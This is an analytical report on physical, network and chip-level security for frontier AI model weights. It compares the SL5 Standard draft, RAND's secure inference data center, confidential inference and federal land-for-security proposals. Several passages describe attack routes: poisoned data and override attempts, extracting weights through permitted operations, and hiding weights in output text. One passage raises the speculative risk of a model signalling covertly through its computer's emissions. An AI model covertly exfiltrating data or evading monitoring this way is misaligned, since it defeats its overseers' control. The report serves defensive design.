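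Data from outside first goes to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. There, automated detectors screen text, images, audio, video and code for poisoned training examples, attempts to override a model's instructions, and similar attacks. People then review at least a sample of what the detectors flag. The company also records which version of the detector checked which data, so that it can scan old data again when the detectors improve. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection does not stop sophisticated attackers, so the detectors will need to improve.

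### The building and its doors

The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous barrier, including where pipes, ducts and cables pass through it. The barrier must also muffle speech. A Red Zone may have windows only if a safety code requires them, and they must not open and must block radio waves and the view from outside.

Metal shielding keeps radio signals from leaving, and separate power conditioning keeps anyone from learning what the machines are doing by monitoring the power lines. All equipment must be wired. Wireless devices, microphones, cameras and videoconferencing systems are not allowed in a Red Zone.

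Servers that process covered models also need shielded racks inside the shielded room. The draft adopts an NSA specification that requires 100 decibels of attenuation between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, so only one ten-billionth of a signal's power gets through. The racks are meant to protect against eavesdroppers and to stop an advanced model from deliberately varying its computer's emissions to send a message. Thiergart and colleagues present the second danger as a possibility and cite no case of it.

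Every entrance has a mantrap, a small vestibule with interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person trying to follow the first through. Alarms cover the entry points, and motion detectors cover the interior. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked in government-approved containers while the room is empty. Running servers can't be locked in containers, so the 5-minute limit would seem to apply to a server hall.

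At least two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times. Only staff at SenL-5, the highest of the standard's five sensitivity levels, may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including repair technicians and staff one level below, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit.

This rule fits a server hall better than an office. SenL-5 is meant for the custodians of the weights, presumably a small group. But any office with access to the SL5 Network is also a Red Zone, so a researcher who never touches the weights would need either SenL-5 or a custodian in the room all day. A company would have to give SenL-5 to many more people than the custodians, or a later version of the draft would need a separate rule for offices.

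### Cables between buildings

When traffic from a Weight Enclave leaves the enclave's Red Zone, it must travel through a protected distribution system, a hardened conduit with alarms that detect tampering. This makes sense between neighboring buildings but would be hard to do over hundreds of miles. The draft is inconsistent about whether long connections need the conduits. Its overview describes them as a measure for nearby connections, but the detailed control requires them for all enclave traffic that leaves the zone.

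Traffic between sites also passes through at least two encryptors in a row, each from a different manufacturer, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one must still get past the other. Thiergart and colleagues take this from the NSA's "Rule of Two". Both devices must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a federal standard for cryptographic hardware. The government and its contractors can get stronger encryptors that the NSA certifies for classified traffic, and the draft suggests that a company may prefer those if the government cooperates.

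The SL5 Network is therefore "air-gapped" only in a qualified sense. No outside computer may connect to it, but its encrypted traffic may cross long stretches of land that the company doesn't control. A network with several sites depends on its encryptors, as well as on having no internet connection, for its isolation.

### What the chips would have to do

In an ordinary server, the main processor controls the AI accelerators and can read much of what they hold. An attacker who takes over the server's operating system may therefore be able to steal the weights from the accelerator's memory, even if the building is physically secure. The SL5 Standard treats the accelerator as a separate secure system that must protect the weights even from its host server.

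Each chip would have an identity key built in at the factory. Before receiving anything sensitive, it would prove to the sender which chip it is and which firmware it started with, a step called attestation. The weights would arrive encrypted. The chip would block the server's access to the relevant memory, decrypt the weights, do the calculation, encrypt the result and only then restore the server's access. Data moving directly between accelerators would also be encrypted. The chip would run only signed programs and resist physical tampering, for instance by erasing its secrets if someone opened it.

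Current products do some of this. Thiergart and colleagues find that in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area in the server's main processor. The accelerator does not control either, so an attacker who broke into that area could undermine both. Commercial security models also exclude physical attacks, which a state with a recruited technician could attempt.

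Signing every program has a limitation too, because an attacker can combine permitted operations into a forbidden one. Running a model involves repeatedly multiplying tables of weights by lists of numbers. If a list contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros, the result is one column of the table. An attacker who controls the order of operations and can see the results could therefore copy the weights column by column, using only approved instructions.

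The draft describes two possible defenses. In Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, the chip's firmware checks that operations run in an approved sequence. Alternatively, a company can fuse many operations into one larger program and verify that the program never exposes its intermediate results. The company could do this without waiting for a chip maker, but its software would be more complicated. The draft leaves open whether either method would work for training and research at full scale.

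A chip maker has to include security features before it sends a design to the factory, so a customer who asks for them afterward must wait for the next generation of chips. This is a good argument for publishing an incomplete standard early. It also means the 2028/2029 target depends on a few chip companies that the Task Force can only try to persuade.

The draft covers the rest of the supply chain in less detail. For counterfeit parts, subcontractors and screening outside developers, it mostly refers companies to an existing NIST guide, SP 800-161. Companies would also keep an inventory of suppliers, look for alternatives to critical ones and inspect important parts, for example with X-rays.

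### Which classified rules change

The physical requirements start from ICD 705, the directive behind SCIFs, with changes for a private company.

| Subject | Classified practice | SL5 Standard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected information | Sensitive compartmented information | Covered models and related secrets | Replaced |
| Approval of the facility | A government Accrediting Official | The company's chief security officer or site security manager | Replaced |
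| Trust in staff | Government clearances | Private vetting, up to SenL-5 | Replaced |
| Protected cabling | Required for unencrypted traffic | Required for all Weight Enclave traffic leaving the Red Zone | Tightened |
| Shielding | Depends on an expert's review of the site | Required for Red Zones, with extra shielding for racks that process covered models | Tightened |
| Extent of ICD 705 | Applies in full unless someone grants a waiver | An "applicable subset" | Left open |

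Because the draft is written for a private setting, the company would screen staff itself instead of having them apply for clearances. Staff would fill out a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's long questionnaire for clearance applicants, and the company would check the answers against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. It would also interview people at the top two levels and their references. It would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Obligations would also increase with level, from an ordinary confidentiality agreement to reporting foreign contacts, giving notice of travel and accepting restrictions on later jobs.

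Changing the accreditor has the larger effect on what an SL5 label would mean. Under ICD 705, an official who wants to waive a rule must ask someone else. In the SL5 Standard, the company's security chief approves the company's own building, and the draft names no outsider who could object. Even an honest chief may have an employer that has spent billions of dollars and wants to start work soon. Thiergart and colleagues themselves say it is unresolved whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

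Where the draft tightens the rules, it calls for two protections when classified practice may require only one. For example, ordinary SCIF rules let encryption substitute for a protected cable, while the draft calls for both. Using both would also make it harder for an attacker to record encrypted traffic and store it until the encryption can be broken, though Thiergart and colleagues do not give this reason.

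The draft by Thiergart and colleagues says that only a subset of ICD 705 applies, depending on whether a company mainly fears theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage, dangerous behavior by the models and theft of research ideas. It doesn't list which provisions go with which threat, though the choice affects how every wall is built. For example, nobody can steal two terabytes of weights by eavesdropping, but a good research idea may be short enough to overhear in one sentence. A company that cared only about weights might therefore skip soundproofing in a server hall, while one that wanted to protect its ideas would need it in every meeting room. The draft requires soundproofing in all Red Zones. It also suggests that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 with additions for AI data centers.

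### How much data may leave an enclave

The strongest protection around a Weight Enclave is a physical limit on how fast data can leave it. The limit has to be low enough that stealing the weights would take too long, even if nobody noticed the theft. The SL5 Standard sets no figure for this limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* mentions similar proposals, which rely on the size of the weights, as RAND's SL4 limit does.

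Take a model with two trillion weights. If each weight takes one byte, the file is 2 terabytes (TB), or 2,000,000,000,000 bytes. A year has about 31.5 million seconds. To make a complete theft last a year, the limit must be

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second,

or 63 kilobytes per second (kB/s). If a token of text takes up 4 bytes, the enclave can send out about 16,000 tokens a second. At an assumed 50 tokens a second for each AI agent, that is enough for some 320 agents working at once. This is a useful amount of output for a research group and a tiny amount for a company that wants a model to run its whole research program.

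The calculation also assumes that the thief needs the file exactly as it is. Companies often store weights less precisely to save memory, and at 4 bits per weight the same model takes half the space. RAND advised in 2024 that defenders should assume the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the full file.

| What the thief needs | Size | Time to steal it at 63 kB/s | Limit for a one-year theft | Output at that limit |
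|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights at one byte each | 2 TB | 1 year | 63 kB/s | 16,000 tokens a second |
| A 4-bit copy | 1 TB | 6 months | 32 kB/s | 8,000 tokens a second |
| A tenth of the original file | 0.2 TB | About 5 weeks | 6.3 kB/s | 1,600 tokens a second |

In the last row, only 32 agents could work at full speed. Having several enclaves makes the problem worse because a thief could take a different part of the model from each, as with the separate devices in RAND's SL4 scheme. The company would therefore have to set the limits for all its enclaves together.

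Some facts favor the defender. A thief hiding among legitimate traffic could use only part of the capacity. Stolen data would first reach the wider SL5 Network, which has no internet connection, so the thief would still have to get it out of a Red Zone. A year's delay is also more useful if the company replaces its models quickly, because the thief ends up with an old model.

The company can also send less data out of the enclave. The enclave can remove the long intermediate reasoning that many models write and release only the answer, or combine many results into a summary. A covered model can write a short plan for an experiment and leave the details to a less capable model outside. The company can also move systems that exchange a lot of data with the covered model into the enclave, though they must then follow its strict rules on software. All this depends on the weights being much larger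 than the output the company needs, which Thiergart and colleagues say they assume.

Training at more than one site is much harder. While a model trains, machines calculate a gradient, a list of numbers used to adjust each weight. For the example model, this list could be about as large as the weights. If two sites exchange 2 TB once a day, they need a link that carries about 23 megabytes per second. Modern fiber can easily do this, but the rate is about 365 times the limit and would let an attacker steal the whole model in a day.

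Compressing the update does not solve the problem if the thief can compress the weights just as much, because the ratio is still 365. The draft therefore keeps each enclave within a single facility and requires bulk transfers to travel on encrypted drives. It speculates that a company could do some reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves through feedback on its attempts) by exchanging drives daily. A courier could easily carry 2 TB, but training across sites normally combines updates far more often than once a day. Unless new methods allow less frequent or much smaller exchanges, the rule pushes companies toward one enormous site for each training run.

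### What the draft leaves unsettled

Thiergart and colleagues single out three questions with large consequences: whether private vetting can be good enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect hostile data, and whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several encryptors in a row. They ask for evidence and say it may change the requirements. If the links cannot be made safe, the problem would affect researchers at distant offices as well as training, because they also reach the SL5 Network over such links.

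The draft also does not settle whether a Weight Enclave needs its own racks, its own room or its own building. It leaves open whether shielded racks need the full 100 decibels, which class of protection against stray signals a Red Zone needs, and how to separate power, cooling and fire suppression that several zones share. The draft is meant to let companies start building early, but an architect would need these answers before drawing the floor plan. A company that started building now would have to guess, or assume the strictest answer and perhaps overspend.

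The draft also lacks a bandwidth threshold, a tested way to certify the detectors and a plan for keeping a site connected when an encryptor fails and shuts the link. It leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time and whether the federal encryption standard is strong enough against the attackers it names. The requirements for staff outside the United States and for states whose privacy laws restrict monitoring are unfinished.

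### RAND's secure inference data center

RAND's design avoids many of these problems because the facility would only run trained models, not train them. Running a trained model is called inference, so RAND calls the facility a secure inference data center (SIDC). It would receive a trained model, take in questions and send back answers, while protecting the weights, the algorithms and the users' data against theft and tampering.

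The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, so that a break-in to one does not open the others. The parts are connected by data diodes, which pass data in only one direction. A simple diode can be an optical fiber with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Even an attacker with complete control of the receiving computer cannot send a signal back through the fiber, because that end has no transmitter.

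Most ordinary network software doesn't work over a diode, because it resends any message that isn't acknowledged and a diode can't carry acknowledgments back to the sender. An inference service also has to receive questions and return answers, which presumably requires separate one-way paths. RAND's third technique, formal verification, applies to the protocols for these exchanges.

A mathematical proof about a protocol could rule out whole classes of attack, including malformed messages that make a receiver run hidden commands, but it would not by itself show that an answer is harmless. A compromised model server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text, and an outward-pointing diode would let that text through. Limits on the volume and form of answers would therefore still matter, as they do at the edge of a Weight Enclave.

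RAND describes its method as running from concept to circuit. The engineers start with the few functions the facility needs, leave out everything else, and use formal methods on the components that need the most trust. The software stays fixed, which is inconvenient but suits verification, because a proof about one version of a program may not hold after an update.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March 2026 presentation by Comer and Young (2026), shows how designers can arrive at such a facility when protecting an AI data center from a state attacker. Comer works at RAND, and the design choices are very similar to those of the SIDC, although the slides do not mention it. The two used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method that begins with the losses a system must prevent, whereas many security reviews begin with a list of threats and add a control for each.

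Comer and Young listed the steps of the data center's work, cut every step and feature they could, and then specified how the remaining parts must behave. They repeated this until they had a design with custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, few physical deliveries and very few people on site. The data center works intermittently and tolerates delay, so users may have to wait for answers. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

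This directly challenges the SL5 Standard, whose overlay on a catalog of controls is close to the approach that Comer and Young criticize. But their alternative is easier to apply when the facility has one fixed job. A research company cannot list all its steps in advance and cut the unnecessary ones, because it does not yet know which experiments it will run.

RAND concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make an SIDC unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments. National security is the most natural fit, since intelligence analysts already work in closed rooms with restricted systems. Emergency response is a more surprising recommendation. An SIDC could be valuable in a crisis because it doesn't depend on public networks, but only if responders can reach it and its software already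 does what they need.

RAND also claims that companies or governments can build an SIDC today with proven technologies. In 2024 it called SL5 "currently not possible" and expected special hardware for serving protected models to take about five years. These statements conflict less than they appear to, because the SIDC excludes training and constant public access, which made the earlier problem so hard. But RAND's next recommended step is detailed design and prototyping, so "today" seems to mean that the necessary technologies exist, but nobody has yet shown that a complete facility works at the scale of a frontier model or withstands testing by skilled attackers.

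If it works, the SIDC would suit the small government pilots that Nevo proposed in 2025, which were also meant to run finished models without large-scale training. It could also depend less on future chips than the SL5 Standard does. With the entire server hall behind one-way links, an outside attacker would gain less from a weakness between a processor and its accelerator, though the weakness would still help a technician who gets inside.

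### Confidential inference

A third approach is meant to keep the weights secret in a building that their owner may not control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer could run its model on a cloud company's machines without letting the cloud company read the weights, and how customers could use the model without letting either company read their questions. Pattern Labs is a security firm now called Irregular, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 report.

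The basis is confidential computing, whose protected area is called a trusted execution environment. The operating system cannot read its memory, and the usual tools for inspecting a running program do not work on it. The weights would reach this area in several steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and approves the exact software that may use them.
2. When the protected area starts, the hardware measures the software in it and signs a record of the result.
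3. A key service compares the record with the approved version and releases the decryption key only if they match.
4. The weights become readable only inside the protected area, which answers the customer's question and encrypts the answer before sending it out.

The numbers have to be decrypted for the calculation. Methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for inference at the necessary scale and speed.

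AI accelerators complicate the scheme because they are separate from the main processor. In the cleanest arrangement, which the SL5 Standard requires, the accelerator has its own protected area and the decryption key never leaves it. The server only passes along encrypted data it cannot read. In another version, a protected area in the main processor decrypts the data, encrypts it again and sends it to the accelerator's protected area, so both areas must be secure. An accelerator without a protected area can work as an extension of the main processor's, but it does not protect itself.

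Parts of this are available now. When the paper came out in June 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered confidential computing on their clouds, and NVIDIA's H100 accelerator supported it. But the paper does not cover training, fine-tuning or interpretability research, and it notes that an insecure backup of the weights can defeat the whole system. It also treats the accelerator as a single device and leaves out the connections between accelerators. This is a serious omission for frontier use, because the largest models then had up to a few trillion weights and had to be spread over many chips.

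For the top two security levels, RAND's 2024 conditions for confidential computing include protection against physical attack. This is the hardest condition to meet with commercial chips, and it makes a secure building necessary again. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the developer of a dangerous model may want to prevent even its own staff from having direct access to the weights from the start of training, which their inference design cannot do alone.

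### Training, research and inference

| | SL5 Standard | SIDC | Confidential inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, with each enclave in one facility | No | Outside its scope |
| Research | Yes, though code that touches the weights needs testing and a signature | Very little, because the software is fixed | Outside its scope |
| Inference | For the company's own work | For national security, emergency response and pilots | For ordinary customers as well |
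| Main protection | SCIF-style building, isolated network, limited output and secure chips | Separated systems, data diodes and verified links | Isolation and encryption inside processors |
| Readiness | Target of 2028/2029, with some chip features still missing | Buildable now according to RAND, but still in need of detailed design | Partly on sale, with gaps in physical protection |

Only the SL5 Standard tries to protect a model while a company is making it. This fills a gap, because *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a February 2026 analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, found that the most commonly used security standards were not designed for AI training. Protection during training matters for the SIDC too, because a spy who copied the weights during training would still have them after the finished model moved to a secure inference facility behind data diodes.

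The designs could work together. A company might train a model in a Weight Enclave, carry it on encrypted drives to an SIDC for government users, and use confidential computing inside both. This resembles RAND's 2024 plan to train on an isolated network and serve the model from special hardware.

The SL5 Network has no publicly accessible parts, and RAND does not recommend SIDCs for general use. A developer that sold access to a covered model over the internet would need another copy in a less secure place, perhaps protected by confidential computing, and a thief would target that copy. The developer would have to keep the model to itself, sell only a weaker one, or accept that the secure data center protects only some of the copies. Either of the first two choices would mean giving up sales of its best model, but Thiergart and colleagues expect the first to become more attractive as models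 do more of a company's own research.

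## Offering land, power and permits in return for security

Facilities like those RAND and the SL5 Task Force designed would take a company money and time to build, and no government rulebook requires them. Starting in late 2024, several proposals tried to give companies an incentive by having the government help them get land, electricity and permits faster in return for protecting their models against foreign states. IFP made the fullest case for this exchange in early 2025, shortly after President Biden signed a similar executive order. President Trump revoked that order in July.

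### The argument for an exchange

IFP's argument has four steps:

1. AI companies underinvest in security because they are racing one another.
2. Their main bottleneck is electricity.
3. The federal government can relieve that bottleneck.
4. Companies will therefore accept security requirements in exchange for help.

IFP calls the underinvestment a market failure because the public would suffer much of the harm from a stolen model. But even a company willing to spend enough can't buy AI chips with all the features in the SL5 Standard, or an intelligence agency's knowledge of how other states attack. IFP largely accepts this. It names expertise alongside cost as the problem and wants the intelligence agencies to supply that expertise. The government would therefore have to offer more than permits in the exchange, because a company can't meet a requirement that depends on agency help until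 the help arrives.

The claim about electricity looks odd next to IFP's own figures, which put power at only about 5 percent of the yearly capital cost. For NVIDIA's H100 chip, IFP estimates that cost at $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over four years. The chip draws up to 0.7 kilowatts. With 80 percent utilization, 25 percent extra for overhead and a price of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity costs

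0.7 × 0.8 × 1.25 × 8,760 hours × $0.09 ≈ $552.

Free electricity would therefore save a company very little. If the chip sits idle for a month because the site has no power, the company wastes about $940 of capital, which would pay for more than a year and a half of the chip's electricity. So the government can help much more by providing power early than by lowering its price.

In early 2025, companies had good reason to expect delays in getting power for data centers. IFP reported that a new transmission line took ten years on average and that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. But companies were also finding power on their own, and each such deal makes the government's offer slightly less valuable. Microsoft agreed to buy all the power from a restarted nuclear plant at Three Mile Island for 20 years, Amazon invested $500 million in a reactor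 company, and Gulf states were offering cheap fuel and large investments.

It is also unclear how much the government could speed up these projects, because its involvement causes some of the delay. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions before approving them, and IFP notes that using federal land or money subjects a data center to that law. A company that builds on private land with its own money may avoid the review, so some of the permitting relief on offer would only offset a requirement created by accepting the government's help.

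Equipment shortages are harder to fix by government order, because giving data centers priority for turbines doesn't produce more turbines. IFP proposes using every available energy source, including new ones. For example, it calculates that geothermal plants could supply 5 gigawatts (GW) from 500 groups of three wells, with each group producing 10 megawatts. The oil and gas industry drills far more than 1,500 wells in five years, so the drilling looks feasible, but IFP concedes that advanced geothermal had not yet generated power at close to this scale.

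Whether companies would accept conditions depends on what they can get without them. Suppose the government's program brings power two years sooner and the security work delays the company by six months. The company gains 18 months and should join. If it could instead get power without conditions only three months later than the program would deliver it, joining would delay it by three months and it should refuse. SL5 would slow a company down much more than a few basic controls, so the government has to offer more in return for it.

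Companies seem to want what the government can offer. Anthropic, for instance, has asked for leased federal land and faster environmental review, though this doesn't show that companies would accept SL4 in return. IFP also points to earlier federal funding that came with security conditions. Utilities that took federal smart-grid grants in 2009 had to build cybersecurity into their plans. Chip makers that took subsidies under the CHIPS and Science Act had to limit certain expansion in countries such as China and show how they would protect their manufacturing secrets, and the Commerce Department could take money back from those that broke the terms.

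In the precedents, companies could get the money only by signing an agreement. But the government could give faster permits to everyone, and then it couldn't trade them for security. Even then, it would still control other scarce things, such as leases on its own land, loans and priority for turbines, and could attach conditions to those. This would work only if officials cared enough about security to risk losing some projects over it.

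Even a signed agreement has weaknesses. The government's leverage is greatest before construction, when it can withhold a permit. Once a 5 GW site is running, closing it would hurt the government's own aims as well as the company's, so the contract needs smaller penalties that officials would be willing to use. The weights may also leave the site. IFP expects companies to train models wherever power is available and serve customers from data centers closer to those customers. IFP proposes requirements for the builders, operators and users of the new data centers, but it doesn't specify whether the requirements would still apply to a model moved to an older data center elsewhere.

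### Special Compute Zones

IFP's Special Compute Zones would be regions where companies could quickly build training clusters of at least 5 GW each. IFP estimated that this was about 50 times the size of the largest AI clusters at the time, and it wanted tens to hundreds of gigawatts nationwide. The zones could include federal land, sites with existing nuclear plants, coal plants near retirement that already have grid connections, and areas suited to geothermal power. A White House "AI data center czar" would lead the search for sites and coordinate the agencies.

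IFP proposes speeding up construction by using the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the president intervene in the economy to secure supplies for national defense, and exceptions in environmental law.

| Legal tool | What IFP would use it for | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title I | Make suppliers fill data center orders for turbines, transformers and switchgear first | Other buyers wait longer unless output grows |
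| DPA, Title III | Offer loans and purchase agreements with security conditions, and possibly waive environmental review | DPA projects have gone through review until now, and regulations require it |
| NEPA emergency provision | Replace the usual review with a faster arrangement | The White House's environmental council must be consulted, and the precedent IFP cites is the 1990 Gulf War |
| NEPA rules on classified projects | Keep environmental documents from the public, which makes lawsuits harder | Helps only where the details qualify as classified |
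| Endangered Species Act, section 7(j) | Exempt a project from the act | The Defense Secretary must find the project necessary for national security |
| Categorical exclusions | Skip lengthy NEPA review for types of action with little environmental effect | Suits preliminary work better than construction |

The categorical exclusions are perhaps the most practical of these tools. IFP cites a 2014 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found that full environmental impact statements completed in 2012 took an average of 4.6 years. At the Energy Department, an exclusion typically took one or two days. The developer of a small reactor may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on design and licensing before it can draw on a federal loan, because the loan has to wait for the environmental review. An exclusion for early work that doesn't disturb the land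 would let the department pay out the loan in stages.

The waiver under Title III is much bolder. Title III's lending powers apply "without regard to the limitations of existing law", and IFP thinks this might let agencies skip NEPA review for the most important projects and even override state and local rules. IFP admits that this would break with current practice. It expects courts to defer to the government on national security, but a company deciding where to invest tens of billions of dollars may not want to rely on that prediction.

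Others want to use the same federal leverage for other purposes. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* argues that Congress may require data centers on public land to comply with state and local permitting, even where the local authority refuses a permit. Its concerns include water and transmission lines. A company will accept only so many conditions for a given benefit, so the government may have to choose between protections for local communities and protections for model weights when it negotiates a lease.

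IFP would also have the government help with the security work itself. Contacts in the intelligence community would advise companies on theft, sabotage and attempts to shut a site down. The Defense and Energy Departments would assist with design, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would help define the threats and look for ways an attacker could defeat the designs. A team drawing on the NSA, the CIA, Cyber Command and other agencies would regularly try to break into finished data centers, using the most sophisticated known attacks. Agencies would screen staff with access to sensitive hardware or data, and could track and guard shipments and check devices on arrival. National laboratories and research agencies would work on confidential computing across whole clusters and on protecting chips from physical attack.

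This help is the strongest part of the proposal. The SL5 Standard leaves a company to vet its own staff and approve its own building, while IFP would give the company testers and screeners with access to secrets that no private firm has. But IFP doesn't estimate the budget or staff required, and a few agencies would have to serve many large sites at once. Federal coordination also remained a problem in June 2026, when the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* recommended an interagency mechanism to improve it and streamline threat assessment.

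### The standards companies would have to meet

IFP names seven standards and frameworks that companies should follow.

| Standard or framework | What it would add |
|---|---|
| CMMC, Level 3 | Government-checked protection of unclassified defense information against state-level hackers |
| Zero Trust Maturity Model, "Optimal" level | Automated monitoring, and access for each user to only what a task requires |
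| FedRAMP High | Controls for cloud services that hold highly sensitive unclassified data |
| Secure Software Development Framework | Practices that reduce flaws in software as developers write it |
| AI addendum to that framework | Further practices for powerful AI models |
| NIST SP 800-171 | Protection of controlled unclassified information |
| FIPS 140-3 | Requirements for cryptographic hardware |

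Most of the list comes from rules for unclassified information. CMMC, FedRAMP High and SP 800-171 were written for such information, and the software frameworks apply to all software. The list omits ICD 705 and TEMPEST, so a company could comply with it in an ordinary building with windows, unshielded servers and a permanent internet connection. IFP wants research on physical attacks but sets no rules for the room that holds the servers.

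RAND's SL4 also includes CMMC, FedRAMP High and SP 800-171, but it adds many measures that come from no existing standard, such as physical limits on how fast data can leave. IFP's list thus contains some of SL4's compliance requirements without the measures that do most to prevent theft of the weights. IFP writes that these standards are a useful baseline but not "a complete and well-targeted set of security measures" against the most sophisticated attackers.

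That admission complicates the exchange, because a contract needs terms that an inspector can check. An auditor can establish whether a company meets FedRAMP High, but meeting it does not stop a top intelligence service. If the contract required only the listed standards, the government would grant power and permits for too little security. "Sufficient" security against such a service is the right goal, but a contract based on that goal alone would be hard to enforce, because a company and an agency could argue for years about whether a site had reached it.

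Two later versions of the proposal deal with this gap differently. In comments to the government in March 2025, the Institute for Progress (2025) kept four of the standards, said the government should adapt them, and asked the Defense Department to build and operate a pilot AI cluster at SL4. It wrote that no AI training data center had reached that level, though one probably could within a few years. Existing classified data centers were not a ready model because they do not have to meet the same scale and performance demands. A pilot would let the government learn what SL4 involves before requiring it in leases.

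The other version, the Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* by IFP's Tim Fist, drops the named standards and calls for "rapid development of improved security specifications". This reflects the state of the standards more accurately, but the security requirements in the exchange would initially be undefined.

### The federal-lands memo

The Foundation for American Innovation made a looser proposal a few months before IFP's. Its December 2024 memo, *Unlocking Federal Lands for AI Compute Infrastructure*, argues for opening federal land to AI data centers through public-private partnerships. Companies would compete for leases, and incentives tied to performance would steer them toward public goals.

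The memo's executive summary says that security protocols "must be more stringent than those for conventional data centers" because some of the work may involve national security or cutting-edge research. It doesn't specify which attackers the protocols should stop or what standard they should meet. A conventional data center may have no particular protection against a foreign state, so a company could meet this requirement by installing better locks and still fall far short of SL4.

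The memo also treats security differently from IFP's plan, which makes it a condition of federal help. The memo lists security among many considerations for choosing and running a site, alongside fiber connections, cooling, natural hazards, workforce and the environment. It also presents federal land as a way to strengthen security, though land alone adds little. The two organizations' positions are similar in principle, however. Both were among the publishers of *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (2025), which contains Fist's version of the exchange.

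### Executive Order 14141

In his last week in office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). It told the Defense and Energy Departments each to identify, if possible, at least three sites that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. It defined these as data centers able to develop a model that roughly matches or surpasses the state of the art. The companies could own what they built. They would aim to start construction by January 1, 2026, and run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

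The text in the Federal Register (2025) contains these security duties:

| Clause | What a company would have to do |
|---|---|
| 4(e) | Submit a security plan with its bid, including rules on access for people and materials |
| 4(g)(iv) | Compete partly on its security measures and its ability to carry them out, one of 16 criteria |
| 4(h)(iv) | Follow technical standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security |
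| 4(h)(v) | Agree to joint research and evaluations of its models with the AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST |
| 4(h)(vi) | Report its investors, and limit the role of any person or money that the departments consider a security risk |
| 4(h)(vii) | Help assess the national security implications of its models, and give the government access to them for national security uses |
| 4(i) | Follow new regulations on protecting computing hardware, with penalties for violations |

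Clause 4(h)(iv) is the most important because it explicitly mentions model weights. It covers property that a company develops, uses or stores at the site "or in the course of work performed on the site". On a natural reading, the duty would still apply to weights trained on federal land after the company copied them to a private data center, a case that IFP's proposal does not cover.

But the clause required little that was specific. NIST and the AI Safety Institute were to identify "available" standards, and Guo and Tomlinson still found no established standards specifically for AI data center security in 2026. The order also told the two bodies to draw partly on guidance developed under Biden's 2023 order on AI. According to notes in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, that order was revoked on January 20, 2025, six days after Biden signed Executive Order 14141. The duty could have become stricter,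 because the AI Safety Institute was supposed to write new security guidelines for frontier AI.

Clause 4(i) was more specific, giving the Defense Department a year to issue regulations that included suitable FedRAMP High standards and requiring it to review them at least annually. The Energy Department would impose substantively the same rules on its own sites as far as the law allowed. The year would have ended on January 14, 2026, two weeks after the target date for starting construction. Companies might therefore have started building before they knew all the rules, a serious problem for any requirement that affects walls or shielding.

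The departments had to include the lease terms only as far as their legal powers allowed, and only where doing so was consistent with defense, security or the wider public interest. The security clauses did not cover SCIF construction, stray signals, government clearances or disconnection from outside networks, though the departments could have added such requirements through the standards or the leases.

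In return, companies would get access to sites and priority for federal permits, with the goal of issuing all construction permits by the end of 2025. They would pay fair market value for the land and cover the costs of environmental reviews and new transmission lines. They would also have to obtain enough new clean power to match their electricity use hour by hour. The selection criteria included labor standards, effects on local communities and competition in the AI industry. Even without the security terms, these conditions might have deterred a company that wanted only a fast connection to power.

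IFP made three criticisms of the order. It had no comprehensive plan for faster permitting or for the shortage of equipment. It required clean power, although gas turbines would have to meet much of the demand in the near term. (The order did count gas plants as clean if they permanently stored at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide, but this would have been little help to companies that needed power quickly.) And its security requirements were not sufficient to prevent the theft of important AI technology.

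The criticism of the security requirements is fair, but IFP does not say which clause was too weak or what should replace it. FedRAMP High, the one baseline the order names, is also on IFP's own list, which IFP considers insufficient too. The larger difference is that the order would have the AI Safety Institute mostly study the companies' models, while IFP's plan would also have intelligence agencies help defend the buildings.

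### The July 2025 permitting order

President Trump signed a replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. Section 4 revokes Executive Order 14141 in full. This ended the duty to protect model weights, the agreements with the AI Safety Institute, the limits on investors and the planned hardware regulations, which were not due for another six months.

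A data center project now qualifies for help if it meets any one of four tests: its sponsor has committed at least $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of electrical load, it "protects national security", or one of four cabinet secretaries designates it. Suppliers of energy equipment, chips and other components can qualify in the same ways. The minimum for a cluster in a Special Compute Zone is 50 times the 100-megawatt threshold, so the order covers many more projects than the few sites that might train a frontier model.

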